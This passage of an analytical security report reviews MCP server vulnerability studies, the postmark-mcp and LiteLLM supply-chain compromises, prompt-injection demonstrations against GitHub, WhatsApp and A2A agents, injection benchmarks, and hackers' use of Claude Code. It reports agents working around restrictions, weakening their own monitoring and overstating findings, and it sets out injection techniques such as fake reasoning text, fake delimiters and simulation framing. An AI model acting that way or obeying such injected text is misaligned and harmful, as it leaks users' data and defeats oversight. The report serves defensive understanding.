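*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) analyzed 67,057 servers from six public registries. Its tool, MCPInspect, looks for misleading tool descriptions and exploitable flaws in the code. It identified 833 vulnerable servers (1.2%) and 18 with suspicious descriptions (0.03%).

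An earlier study of 1,899 open-source servers found much higher rates. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the study found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of servers and tool poisoning in 5.5%. At Li and Gao's rate, a sample of that size would contain fewer than one server with a suspicious description, but the earlier study found about 100.

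The difference between the servers is too large to be due to chance, and likely arises because the researchers used different definitions, detection rules and ways of choosing servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a later study of how servers change over time, cites a survey of six marketplaces in which more than half of the listed projects were invalid or of little value. Including many such entries lowers the measured rate of problems without making the servers people use any safer.

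In both studies, exploitable mistakes were more common than suspicious descriptions. For the imaginary company with the invoice agent, a carelessly written database connector was probably a greater risk than one designed to steal its data. None of these percentages is a good estimate of how many MCP servers are malicious.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested running servers instead of only reading their code. More than 21,000 server instances were visible on the public internet. During July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 as production MCP servers, tested 414 of them and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities. Some let an attacker send commands to a database, and others let an attacker make the server request data from a cloud provider's internal service. The 68 vulnerabilities affected at most about 16% of the tested servers, which is the share if each was on a different server.

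Of the tested servers, 91.8% lacked OAuth, a standard way of checking what a user may access, though some may have used another method or offered only public information. The 687 tools that could run system commands without access controls are more worrying, because anyone who can reach one may be able to take over the machine.

Padilla also found that 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared within three days, and attributes this to rapid deployment without security review. Test servers and changing network addresses could also explain the disappearances. Whatever the cause, a list of safe servers would soon be out of date.

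All these scans weight unused and popular projects equally. But one malicious release of a package with millions of users can do more damage than hundreds of bad skills that nobody installs, as the confirmed compromises show.

### The Postmark package

The fake email connector in Cisco's report was called postmark-mcp. A developer published it on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, under the name of the email service Postmark. Postmark had its own MCP server on GitHub but says it had not published that server on npm. According to the security company Koi, the developer copied the official code and added one line.

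The first fifteen versions of the postmark-mcp package worked normally, and developers recommended it to one another. Version 1.0.16 introduced a line that added a hidden recipient to every email, at an address on the package developer's server. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates this version to September 17, 2025.

Koi found the change when its automated monitoring flagged the new version's behavior. Its researchers contacted the developer, who did not answer but deleted the package from npm. As The Stack pointed out, people who had already installed it still had to remove it and replace any passwords or keys it might have leaked. OSV published a malware record, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on September 26, so the malicious version had been available for about nine days.

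The number of victims is unknown. Koi reached its widely quoted figure of 300 organizations by assuming that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each at a separate organization. It then assumed that each organization sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gave 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily. Koi called this a guess, and the inputs are weak. ThaiCERT puts the package's total downloads at about 1,643, including the clean versions, so it can't have had 1,500 new downloads every week for long. Some downloads may also have come from the same company or from automated systems.

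Koi considered the package the first malicious MCP server found in use. It was also a rug pull of the kind Chang lists, so a scan of any of the first 15 versions would have correctly found nothing wrong. Koi sells a service that monitors packages for changes, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the dates and version numbers support it.

### LiteLLM and the compromises of 2026

LiteLLM is a library that lets a program use more than 100 language models through a single interface. Many companies install it without choosing to, because other AI tools depend on it. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages, estimates that people and automated systems install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week.

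Attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on March 24, 2026, after first compromising Trivy, an open-source security scanner from Aqua Security. Security Affairs' *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* traces the campaign to February 28, when an automated bot exploited a flaw in Trivy's development process and stole an access token. Aqua fixed the visible problem, but the attackers kept some access. LiteLLM used Trivy to check its software before release, and the compromised scanner exposed the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The attackers then uploaded the malicious versions directly to PyPI.

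The malicious versions searched each computer for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Attackers could then use a stolen publishing key to compromise another package. Three days later, the same campaign compromised the package of the telephone-service company telnyx. Datadog Security Labs emphasizes that these were the real projects, not imitations, so checking the name carefully, which would have helped against the Postmark package, did not protect users.

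InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports that Callum McMahon of FutureSearch discovered the attack. A bug in the malware helped him find it. According to Trend Micro, the bug kept starting new processes until the computer failed. Without the bug, the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Sources disagree about how long the compromised versions were available and how often they were downloaded. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, and InfoQ counted over 40,000 downloads. PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. At 15 to 20 million installations a week, or about 1,500 to 2,000 a minute, 40 minutes would normally allow at most 80,000 installations across all versions, so PyPI's count fits only its longer period. PyPI's figures are probably more reliable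 because it runs the registry and keeps its records. The smaller figures may cover only one of the two versions.

PyPI's count works out to about 780 downloads a minute. PyPI concludes from this that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM's installations automatically took the newest version. Users who had fixed the version in advance were safe, including those running LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the program with everything it needs.

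The consequences outlasted the malicious versions. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reported in August that, according to the security companies CloudSEK and Hudson Rock, attackers had collected credentials from more than 2,500 organizations. These included Cisco, Samsung, Amazon Web Services and the London Stock Exchange Group. Independent researcher Kevin Beaumont found that some keys still worked almost five months after the attack. The 2,500 figure is the number of organizations exposed to possible break-ins through stolen credentials, not the number of further intrusions.

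In another campaign in May, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two Python packages, including the one Mistral provides for using its models (LiteLLM, 2026). LiteLLM was unaffected because it doesn't use that package to communicate with Mistral.

On October 21, attackers compromised LiteLLM again. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, explains that the company accidentally published a file in May containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. It removed the file but did not cancel the key, which an attacker used in October to obtain an access token for all of LiteLLM's code repositories.

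This time LiteLLM's own release system "built, signed and published" the malicious version, according to the company. A signature verifies that a release came from the holder of the key, as this one did. The case shows a limit of the cryptographic assurance that Cisco wants for models, because if attackers control the release system, a valid signature makes their version look more trustworthy.

The October version was available for about two hours, and the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could reach. Criminals use such access to run models at the victim's expense. No organization had publicly confirmed a breach linked to this release when Martin wrote about it five days later. By then, Australian police had charged two men they accuse of belonging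 to TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack.

PyPI recommends that users wait a few days before installing new versions. A three-day delay would have avoided both LiteLLM compromises, which lasted hours. It would not have prevented the Postmark attack, because the malicious version was available for about nine days. Waiting works only if someone else finds the problem first, and it can delay urgent security fixes.

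### Whether a "SolarWinds of AI" has happened

The SolarWinds hackers put their code into official updates that up to 18,000 customers installed in 2020, then spied on a much smaller number of them, including US government departments. The AI equivalent would be an official release of a widely used model or AI library that carries attackers' code to thousands of organizations and lets the attackers break into some of them.

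According to TechCentral.ie, Cisco forecast an attack in which "a widely used AI library or foundation model is compromised at the source", with an impact severe enough to force industry and governments to act. SecurityInfoWatch adds that poisoned model updates could reach thousands of companies at once.

| Case | What the attackers altered | Downloads | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postmark, September 2025 | An imitation of an MCP server | About 1,643, including clean versions | Stolen emails, number unknown |
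| LiteLLM, March 2026 | The official library | Over 119,000 | Credentials taken from more than 2,500 organizations |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | No public models, as far as the company found | None | Access to internal datasets and credentials |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | The official library, with a valid signature | About 49,000 | Attempts to use stolen cloud credentials |
| Malspark's five models, November 2026 | New model repositories | 2,428 | Number of infections unknown |

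The March attack on LiteLLM closely matches the part of Cisco's forecast about libraries. It came about a month after Cisco published the report, compromised a widely used AI library at the source and exposed thousands of organizations. The attackers had also used stolen credentials to move from one supplier to the next.

The attack was also less serious than SolarWinds in other ways. PyPI withdrew the LiteLLM versions within hours, whereas the SolarWinds hackers stayed hidden for months. There is also much less evidence of later intrusions, although that may change as investigators learn how criminals used the stolen credentials. The method was not specific to AI. The malware stole passwords from computers, which it could have done from any popular library, and it did not alter a model. AI mattered mainly because LiteLLM had spread quickly and often ran on machines with valuable keys.

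The part of the forecast about models has not come true in any known case. The closest event was a breach of Hugging Face itself. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company reported that an autonomous AI agent had entered part of its production systems and gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. Mitchell's *Hugging Face hit by AI agent intrusion in production* (2026) reports that the attack began with a malicious dataset in the company's processing system. OpenAI later disclosed that its models were involved, according to Fortune (2026).

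Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models or datasets. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* cautions that the absence of an unauthorized release doesn't prove the intruder couldn't have made one. An intruder with that ability could have carried out almost exactly the attack Cisco described, so the breach makes Cisco's forecast more plausible but doesn't fulfill it.

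A malicious model update could be harder to detect than the LiteLLM malware. Investigators could read LiteLLM's code to see what the malware stole, but they have no comparable way to read a backdoor in a model's billions of parameters, and the backdoor wouldn't have to crash anyone's computer. But attackers have less reason to try this while they can get working passwords within hours by adding a few lines of code to a popular library.

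## Demonstrations: agents hijacked by what they read

An attacker who can put text in front of an AI agent may not need to compromise any software. In 2025, security researchers placed instructions in a GitHub bug report and in a tool's description, and agents that read them handed over private data. Cisco's 2026 report uses such demonstrations as evidence for its warning about agents. The demonstrations prove that the attacks are possible but provide little evidence of how often they work. Researchers tried to measure this in tests published in 2026, and average success rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to more than 40%.

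### Why a model confuses data with instructions

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) points out that an agent's model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's email as one text, with no structural way to tell them apart. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to rank the operator's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in a document. This makes a model less likely to obey instructions in a document. But models learn this ranking from examples, and unusual wording can still defeat it.

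Databases once had a similar problem. Websites used to combine their own commands and a visitor's input into one string, so a visitor could type a command into a name field and the database would run it. Programmers solved this by sending the two separately, so the database never runs the input as a command. An ordinary language model has no separate channel for data. It has to interpret an email to do anything useful with it, and it interprets instructions in the same way.

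Attackers can also imitate the markers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts the attacks from a public contest into 27 strategies. The most successful strategy was to write text that looked like the model's own reasoning. Fake versions of the symbols that separate one message from the next worked comparatively well against OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

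Even if all outside text were labeled correctly, an agent could not simply ignore the instructions in it, because its task often requires following some of them. An invoice states which account to pay, and a bug report explains how to reproduce the bug. The model has to determine whether an instruction fits the task, and an attacker can write one that seems to.

### Three abilities that are dangerous together

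The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, he lists them as access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and the ability to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, because the agent then has no private data to steal, reads no instructions from outsiders, or can't send the attacker anything.

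The imaginary company's invoice agent has all three, since it can search the accounts database, read the shared inbox and write to suppliers. Removing any one of them would prevent this kind of theft, but would also stop the agent from doing part of its job. The route for sending data out is the easiest to overlook, because it can be any place where the agent can write and the attacker can read, not just email.

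The trifecta describes data theft, but an agent that can make payments or delete files needs only two things to cause harm: exposure to an attacker's text and the power to act on it.

### The GitHub demonstration, step by step

GitHub is a website where programmers store code in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can normally report a problem with a public repository by opening an "issue", and people propose changes through "pull requests". GitHub also provides an MCP server that lets an agent do these things for a user.

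Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on an agent with this connection. The researchers set up an account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories. The attack had five steps, and a tighter permission at any one of them could have stopped it.

1. **The user connects the agent.** The user linked Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, to the GitHub server. The server works through the user's own account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, so the agent could read the private repositories too. The user trusted it with everything in the account. An access key limited to the public repository would have kept the private data out of reach.
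2. **The attacker opens an issue.** It posed as a suggestion for winning the project's author more recognition, and asked for information from the author's other repositories. The owner had trusted strangers to post. Closing the issue page to outsiders would have kept this text out, along with every genuine bug report from outside.
3. **The agent reads the issue.** The user asked Claude to look at the open issues, and the agent then treated a stranger's text as part of the user's request. Restricting it to issues written by the project's own collaborators would have prevented this.
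4. **The agent opens the private repositories.** Nothing in the setup limited an agent working on one project to that project. Invariant Labs proposes a rule that allows only one repository per session, which would have blocked this step.
5. **The agent publishes what it found.** It put the information in a pull request on the public repository, where anyone could read it. Read-only access would have made this impossible. Claude Desktop also asks the user to confirm each action by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking.

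The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. The agent was running on Claude 4 Opus, then one of Anthropic's newest models.

The researchers played both attacker and victim in this demonstration, though Help Net Security calls it a "documented case" from Cisco's report, which could suggest a real theft. The instructions were in plain words on a public page, though the same article describes them as hidden. They went unnoticed only because the user had left the reading to the agent.

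Invariant Labs calls its finding a critical vulnerability affecting GitHub's server, but also says that the server's code is not at fault and that GitHub alone can't fix the problem. The second statement is more accurate, because the server did what the user's account allowed. The harm came from broad access, standing approval and a model that followed a stranger's instructions. Invariant Labs sells software for controlling agents, so it benefits from the conclusion that agents need outside controls. But several of the permissions above are ordinary settings that are free to use.

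### What GitHub changed

GitHub (2025) announced in August that its server would check the agent's tool calls in public repositories for passwords and access keys, and block any call that contained one. This would not have stopped the demonstration from leaking a salary, because the check looks only for passwords and keys. GitHub warned that the feature "won't stop non-secret data leaks".

In December, GitHub (2025) added a default filter that removes invisible characters and hidden formatting from issues and pull requests before they reach the model. This helps against hidden instructions, but the issue in the demonstration was visible. GitHub's optional lockdown mode, also added then, is more relevant because it directly addresses the third step. It hides public-repository content from the agent if the content was written by someone without permission to change the code. This also prevents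 the agent from handling reports from the public, which many maintainers would want it to do.

Lockdown mode later turned out to have its own software flaw. When several people shared one server, it checked permissions as if every request came from the first person to log in. Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* warns that the server could then make wrong decisions about which content was safe. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644*, the protection could fail completely once the first user's login expired. Version 1.1.2 fixed the flaw, which was possible because the correct behavior was clear, but nobody can patch a model so that it always recognizes a stranger's instructions.

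### The WhatsApp demonstration

The attacker's text arrived as data in the GitHub case, but in tool poisoning it arrives in a tool's description. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the name in April 2025 and called the technique a critical vulnerability in MCP itself.

A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated it on an agent connected to both a trustworthy server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages and an attacker's server that offered a random-fact-of-the-day tool. The tool's description was harmless when the user approved it. The next time the attacker's server started, it supplied a new description telling the agent to redirect outgoing WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and add the user's chat history to them.

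The agent never had to use the fact tool. The model read both tools' descriptions together, so one description could change how it used the other tool. Running the attacker's program in isolation would not have stopped the attack, because the program did nothing harmful. The attack did not need to break WhatsApp's encryption, because the agent was entitled to read the messages.

The user still had to confirm the outgoing message, but the confirmation box showed only a bare phone number and what looked like a one-word greeting. The stolen history was far to the right, outside the visible area, so the user could approve the message without seeing everything in it.

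The researchers then tried the attack without a malicious server, by sending the victim a WhatsApp message. This was harder because the message had to imitate the format in which the server delivers chats. The agent leaked the user's contacts instead of the chat history. The researchers suspect that models give less weight to a tool's results than to its description. If so, installing an untrusted connector is riskier than receiving an untrusted message, though an attack by message can work without any mistake by the victim.

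In the first experiment, the protocol let a server replace a tool's description, and the applications did not tell the user. An application could fix that by asking for approval again whenever a description changes. That would not prevent the attack in the second experiment, which has the same cause as the GitHub attack.

### An ordinary flaw in MCP software

TechCentral.ie reports that Cisco's examples of MCP risks also included unauthorized file access and remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's computer. These attacks usually exploit programming mistakes and may not involve deceiving a model.

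A flaw in a WhatsApp MCP server is one example, although it did not allow remote code execution. OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* explains that part of the server accepted requests from other programs on the same computer without checking who sent them. It also accepted any file location for an attachment. Any program running under the user's name could therefore send WhatsApp messages from the user's account and attach private files such as login keys. An attacker first had to be able to run a program on the computer, but stolen login keys might then give access to other machines.

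Version 0.2.1 fixed the flaw, which was entirely in the software, with the usual checks on who makes a request and which files it may access. Updating connectors promptly protects a company against flaws like this one, but not against the message in Invariant Labs' second experiment.

### Agents that deceive other agents

The Agent-to-Agent protocol creates another route for an attacker's text. Each agent publishes an agent card, a short file with its name, address and abilities. A host agent reads the cards to decide which agent should get a task.

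LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle* shows how a card can exploit this. A security consultant at the company created four dummy agents, including one for converting currencies and a rogue one described on its card as good at everything and always the agent to pick. The consultant then asked for the dollar value of a pound. The host model identified the currency agent as made for this, but selected the rogue one. An attacker controlling the rogue agent would see the user's data and could return false answers. The test was one question to one model, so it can't show how often the trick works.

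Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) went further in a simulated system, where instructions in an agent card made the host agent call tools and send a user's personal data to the attacker. This is in effect the same attack as a poisoned tool description, with the instructions placed in the card instead.

Impersonation is partly a result of the protocol's design. Versions from 0.3 onward support signed cards but do not require them, according to Semgrep's *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol*. Mandatory signatures would make it much harder to pose as another company's agent, but they would not prevent exaggeration, since a signed card can still contain false claims.

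**Session smuggling** uses an agent that the victim has already accepted. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, built a financial assistant that asked a malicious research assistant for market news. Before delivering the news, the research assistant sent a series of extra requests, which the financial assistant treated as part of the job. In one test, the requests looked like clarifying questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its instructions, tools and earlier conversation with the user. In the other, the financial assistant bought 10 shares that the user had not asked for. An ordinary chat window would have shown the user only the news summary.

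This is very likely the origin of the scenario in Cisco's report in which a research agent triggers unintended trades. Palo Alto Networks found no flaw in A2A and had not seen criminals use the attack. It attributes the problem to agents trusting their partners by default. It recommends that people approve important actions through a channel the model can't influence, which would have stopped the share purchase.

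In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) put more of the blame on the protocol. They tested six kinds of attack on travel, healthcare and finance versions of a system built from the official A2A samples. Five succeeded every time, and the sixth, fake agent cards, succeeded about 82% of the time.

These rates look worse than they are. In the card test, the agent had to pick the one genuine card from a set that also contained ten altered copies. A random choice would be wrong 91% of the time, so the models did slightly better than guessing, with little to go on. In another test, an agent concealed some of its abilities, and the attack counted as successful if the system did not notice. The sample system apparently had no way to notice, so a 100% rate was almost inevitable. The results show that the official samples lack certain checks, but not how a company's finished system would perform.

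Li and colleagues also found that the same patterns worked on two other systems for connecting agents, usually on every attempt. This supports Palo Alto Networks' view that the weakness extends beyond A2A.

| Case | Where the main fault lay | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub issue | Configuration, combined with the model's weakness | Narrower access, or optional lockdown mode |
| GitHub lockdown mode | Software | Fixed in version 1.1.2 |
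| WhatsApp, changed tool description | Protocol and the user's application | New approval whenever a description changes |
| WhatsApp, file access | Software | Fixed in version 0.2.1 |
| A2A impersonation | Protocol and configuration | Signed cards, available but optional |
| A2A session smuggling | Trust between agents | Human approval of important actions |

The two faults with a complete fix are ordinary software errors. In the other cases, safety depends on the choices of whoever sets up the agent.

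### How often the attacks succeed

A demonstration needs to work only once. The researchers choose the model, the task and the wording, and they usually don't report how many attempts failed. Invariant Labs could have succeeded on the first try or the fiftieth. To estimate how often attacks succeed, testers have to run many of them and count the failures.

The contest that Dziemian and colleagues analyzed provides such a count. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agents used tools such as email and shopping systems, wrote code, or operated a computer by mouse and keyboard. The attacker controlled one piece of outside text and knew which harmful action to aim for. An attack succeeded if it triggered that action and, in nearly all scenarios, left no sign of it in the agent's final answer.

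After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 8,648 successful attacks in 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between scores on a difficult science test and resistance to attack was weak enough to be due to chance.

These rates count only the attacks that the agent also concealed, so they understate how often agents took the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro did what the attacker wanted in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those passed the concealment test, which gives the reported 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, 23.7% of harmful actions passed the test, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its reported rate. A leaked customer list matters to a company even if the agent mentions the leak afterward.

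Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound, because real attackers rarely see the agent's whole conversation or know its tools. That is a good reason to expect lower rates in practice. But the contest also counted every failed experiment by beginners, and a real attacker who reuses text that has already worked could succeed far more than 3.2% of the time. When the researchers took 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, worked with minor changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

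Even the lowest rate, 0.5%, matters when attacks take little effort, because an attacker who sent a message to 1,000 similar agents would hijack five of them on average.

Two studies from October 2026 found higher rates. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models on 40 tasks and found that attackers compromised the agent in 19.6% of attack runs on average, as judged by a model. A simpler automatic check put the figure at 15.4%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest rate, at 41.9%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the more resistant, at 8.4%.

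Claude Haiku 4.5 was also in the contest, where its attack success rate was 1.3%. Its rate in the other test was more than six times as high because the two tests used different tasks, attacks and definitions of success.

*INFUSE* also measured whether the agents finished their work. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 75.0% of tasks without an attack and 52.6% under attack. Resisting the attacks evidently made it less able to finish its work, so an attacker who only wanted to disrupt a company could do so without hijacking the agent.

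In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the usual tests use the wrong kind of attack. Many benchmarks use attacks unrelated to the user's request. In one banking task, for example, the user wants to schedule a regular payment of 50, and the standard attack tells the agent to change the user's password. Gong and colleagues instead had the attacker ask for a payment of 51 or a different date. A model that rejects obviously unrelated instructions may accept such a change because it looks like part of the task.

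They tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and allowed three attempts per task. On question answering and other text tasks, they made 4,197 attempts of each kind on each model. Attacks meant to produce a plausible error had a per-task success rate 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points higher than the standard attacks, depending on the model. For attacks meant to produce a harmful result, the rate was 1.7 to 17.3 points higher. On agent tasks, both kinds also succeeded more often than the standard attacks against every model.

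The contrast was sharpest for Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. Standard attacks succeeded on 3.2% of the text tasks, but attacks designed to cause a plausible error succeeded on 36.7%. Its training apparently taught it to recognize a particular kind of attack more than to distrust instructions in documents.

Some of these errors would do little damage, such as a payment that goes out a day late. But the same method could replace a supplier's account number in the invoice agent's next payment. Gong and colleagues also used fixed, undisguised instructions and did not adapt them to each model, so a persistent attacker would probably do better.

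Scoring mistakes can distort all such figures. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* scored the same set of runs in two ways. The attack success rate was 21.7% when any use of the tool the attacker wanted counted as a success, but 1.2% when the scoring checked what the agent did with the tool. For example, an agent that emails the right supplier has used the email tool but has not leaked anything. In another case, a reported rate of 62.8% fell to zero after correction. The model had read the malicious text in 41 of 43 attacks and refused to follow it each time. With only 41 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%.

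Testing errors can also make agents look safer than they are. The same study describes a test in which a defect removed 91% of the attacks before the agent could read them, but the test still counted them as attempts.

Testers have begun to replace human attackers with trained models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes one such test by Gray Swan, the company that ran the contest. An automated attacker called Shade writes the malicious text. The test uses 85 recorded agent tasks and places the text only where an outsider could plausibly have put it. Shade learned by attacking Claude models, so its methods may work better against them than against other models. For this reason, the technical report advises caution when comparing models from different developers.

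All these rates measure what happens once an attacker tries, not how many people try, so a company can't use them to estimate how likely it is to suffer an attack this year.

### Harm without an attacker

Agents can also take harmful actions when nobody has tried to manipulate them. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. OpenAI has published its own series of cases, including two in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their behavior.

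As in the GitHub demonstration, the agent in these cases was technically able to do something its user did not want. But no outsider was involved, and there was no malicious text for a filter to catch. Narrower access or a required approval could have helped, while lockdown mode would have made no difference.

Cisco's account of agent risk covers such cases only in part. Chang's slides define AI security as ensuring accountability and protecting AI systems from "unauthorized use, availability attacks, and integrity compromise". Apart from accountability, this definition covers only things an attacker does. Cisco's classification of threats also starts from an attacker's goals and then lists methods for achieving them. An agent that gets around a restriction to finish its assigned task doesn't fit, because there is no attacker. The slides do say that AI risk goes beyond traditional attacks,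 and the classification includes a category for agent behavior.

Cisco's advice against giving AI unsupervised control over critical functions applies whatever the cause of the harm. Cisco came closer to describing the problem in later guidance on defending against AI attacks, where it noted that Anthropic's model Mythos Preview usually behaved as intended but had rare, severe failures, such as pursuing incorrectly specified goals.

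## Incident reports: attackers who use AI

In September 2025, Anthropic found that hackers were using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into companies and government agencies. The attackers were the agent's own users, unlike in the GitHub and WhatsApp demonstrations, where outsiders turned an agent against its user. Cisco's statement that a China-linked group automated 80 to 90% of an attack refers to this case. Cisco also predicted that criminals would be able to rent agents that carry out complete break-ins, and by the autumn of 2026 they could download such agents for free.

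### The campaign against about thirty targets

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions". The company spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the affected organizations.

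People chose the targets and built software that split each intrusion into small tasks, gave them to several copies of Claude and tracked the results. Claude mostly used ordinary open-source security-testing programs, which it reached through MCP servers. It surveyed the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. It also kept notes that let another operator take over.

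Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The hackers posed as security firm employees testing a client's defenses, and they gave Claude tasks that each looked harmless on their own. Role-play and splitting up a request are both among the five strategies in Cisco's multi-turn tests.

The operators stepped in to approve the move from surveying to attacking, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to take. Anthropic estimates that each campaign needed perhaps four to six such decisions. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person was involved for 5 to 20 minutes.

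Claude often overstated its findings to the operators. It also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. If "a handful" means four or five, the attackers breached roughly one target in seven. Without a comparison with human hackers attacking the same targets, nobody can tell whether Claude made success more likely or only reduced the effort each attempt took.

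### How Anthropic counted 80 to 90%

Anthropic based its estimate on the speed of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity. It did not publish a list of tasks or a formula.

Sources also differ on what the percentage is a share of. Anthropic attributes 80 to 90% of "tactical operations" to the AI in its full account, but 80 to 90% of "the campaign" in its shorter summary. Help Net Security writes "a cyberattack chain". The first wording is the narrowest and probably the most accurate, since it leaves out choosing the targets and building the software, which people did.

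The percentage can't be a share of working time either. In both of Anthropic's examples, the person accounts for only about 3% to 5% of the combined hours, if the person's shortest time is paired with Claude's shortest and the longest with the longest. Anthropic puts the human share at 10 to 20% of "total effort", so it must have included other work or given more weight to decisions. The figure is best read as an informed estimate that Claude did most of the hands-on work. It doesn't measure how well Claude did that work, and the attackers failed to breach most of the targets.

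Anthropic treats the request rate as proof that the AI acted autonomously. The day after publication, it corrected that rate from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. A person can't type that fast, so the requests must have been automated. But the rate doesn't prove that the AI was making decisions, because a simple scanning program can go faster without making any. Anthropic's better evidence is that it could examine what the hackers asked Claude to do and what Claude did in response.

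### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Security researchers questioned the account within days. Ars Technica quoted Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who did not believe attackers could get models to do so much of what they wanted when the same models frustrate everyone else. Kevin Beaumont, the researcher who later tested the keys stolen through LiteLLM, said the hackers had not invented anything new. Other critics objected that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as internet addresses or samples of the attack code, that defenders could look for in their records.

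Tentler's objection is the weakest of these. Both of the hackers' tricks worked some of the time in Cisco's tests. The hackers also had more trouble than Tentler implies, because Claude's output often misled them.

Anthropic largely concedes Beaumont's point. It describes the tools as standard and says the custom work went into connecting them. It claims a "first" for how little people had to do, but qualifies that claim with "we believe".

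The lack of technical traces is a more serious problem, because outsiders could not check the attribution to China or the number of victims. Anthropic stated the attribution with "high confidence" but did not publish its evidence. The company also has mixed interests. It sells AI and told security teams to experiment with it for defense, but it also had to admit that its product had helped spies.

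Anthropic did not answer this objection for the 2025 campaign, but its September 2026 account of a Russian espionage group names the group's malware and includes technical indicators. Microsoft had already reported on one of the group's methods, which used hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests' devices. This evidence makes Anthropic's investigators more credible in general, though it can't confirm what happened in 2025.

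### The Russian, North Korean and Iranian cases

The other state-backed attacks in Cisco's report involve much less AI autonomy. According to Help Net Security, Russian operators built language models into malware to generate disguised commands. The best-documented example is LAMEHUG, which Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described in July 2025 and linked with moderate confidence to the Russian military intelligence group APT28.

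Malware normally contains the commands it will run. LAMEHUG instead contained plain-language descriptions of what the attackers wanted, such as details of the computer or copies of its documents. It sent these to an open-weight Qwen model hosted through Hugging Face, and the model generated Windows commands for the malware to run. A security program that searches files for known commands would not find them in LAMEHUG. However, the attackers depended on a service that could cut them off.

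The American think tank FDD (2025) wrote that Ukraine had warned that Russia was using AI "to direct some of its cyberattacks". If this refers to LAMEHUG, it overstates the model's role, because the attackers had already decided what to steal and the model translated their instructions into commands.

North Korean workers used AI-generated identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies and earn money for the government. In a misuse report from August 2025, Anthropic described workers who relied on Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass technical interviews and do the work. Many apparently could not program or write professional English without it. North Korea had run such schemes for years, but previously needed trained people to carry them out.

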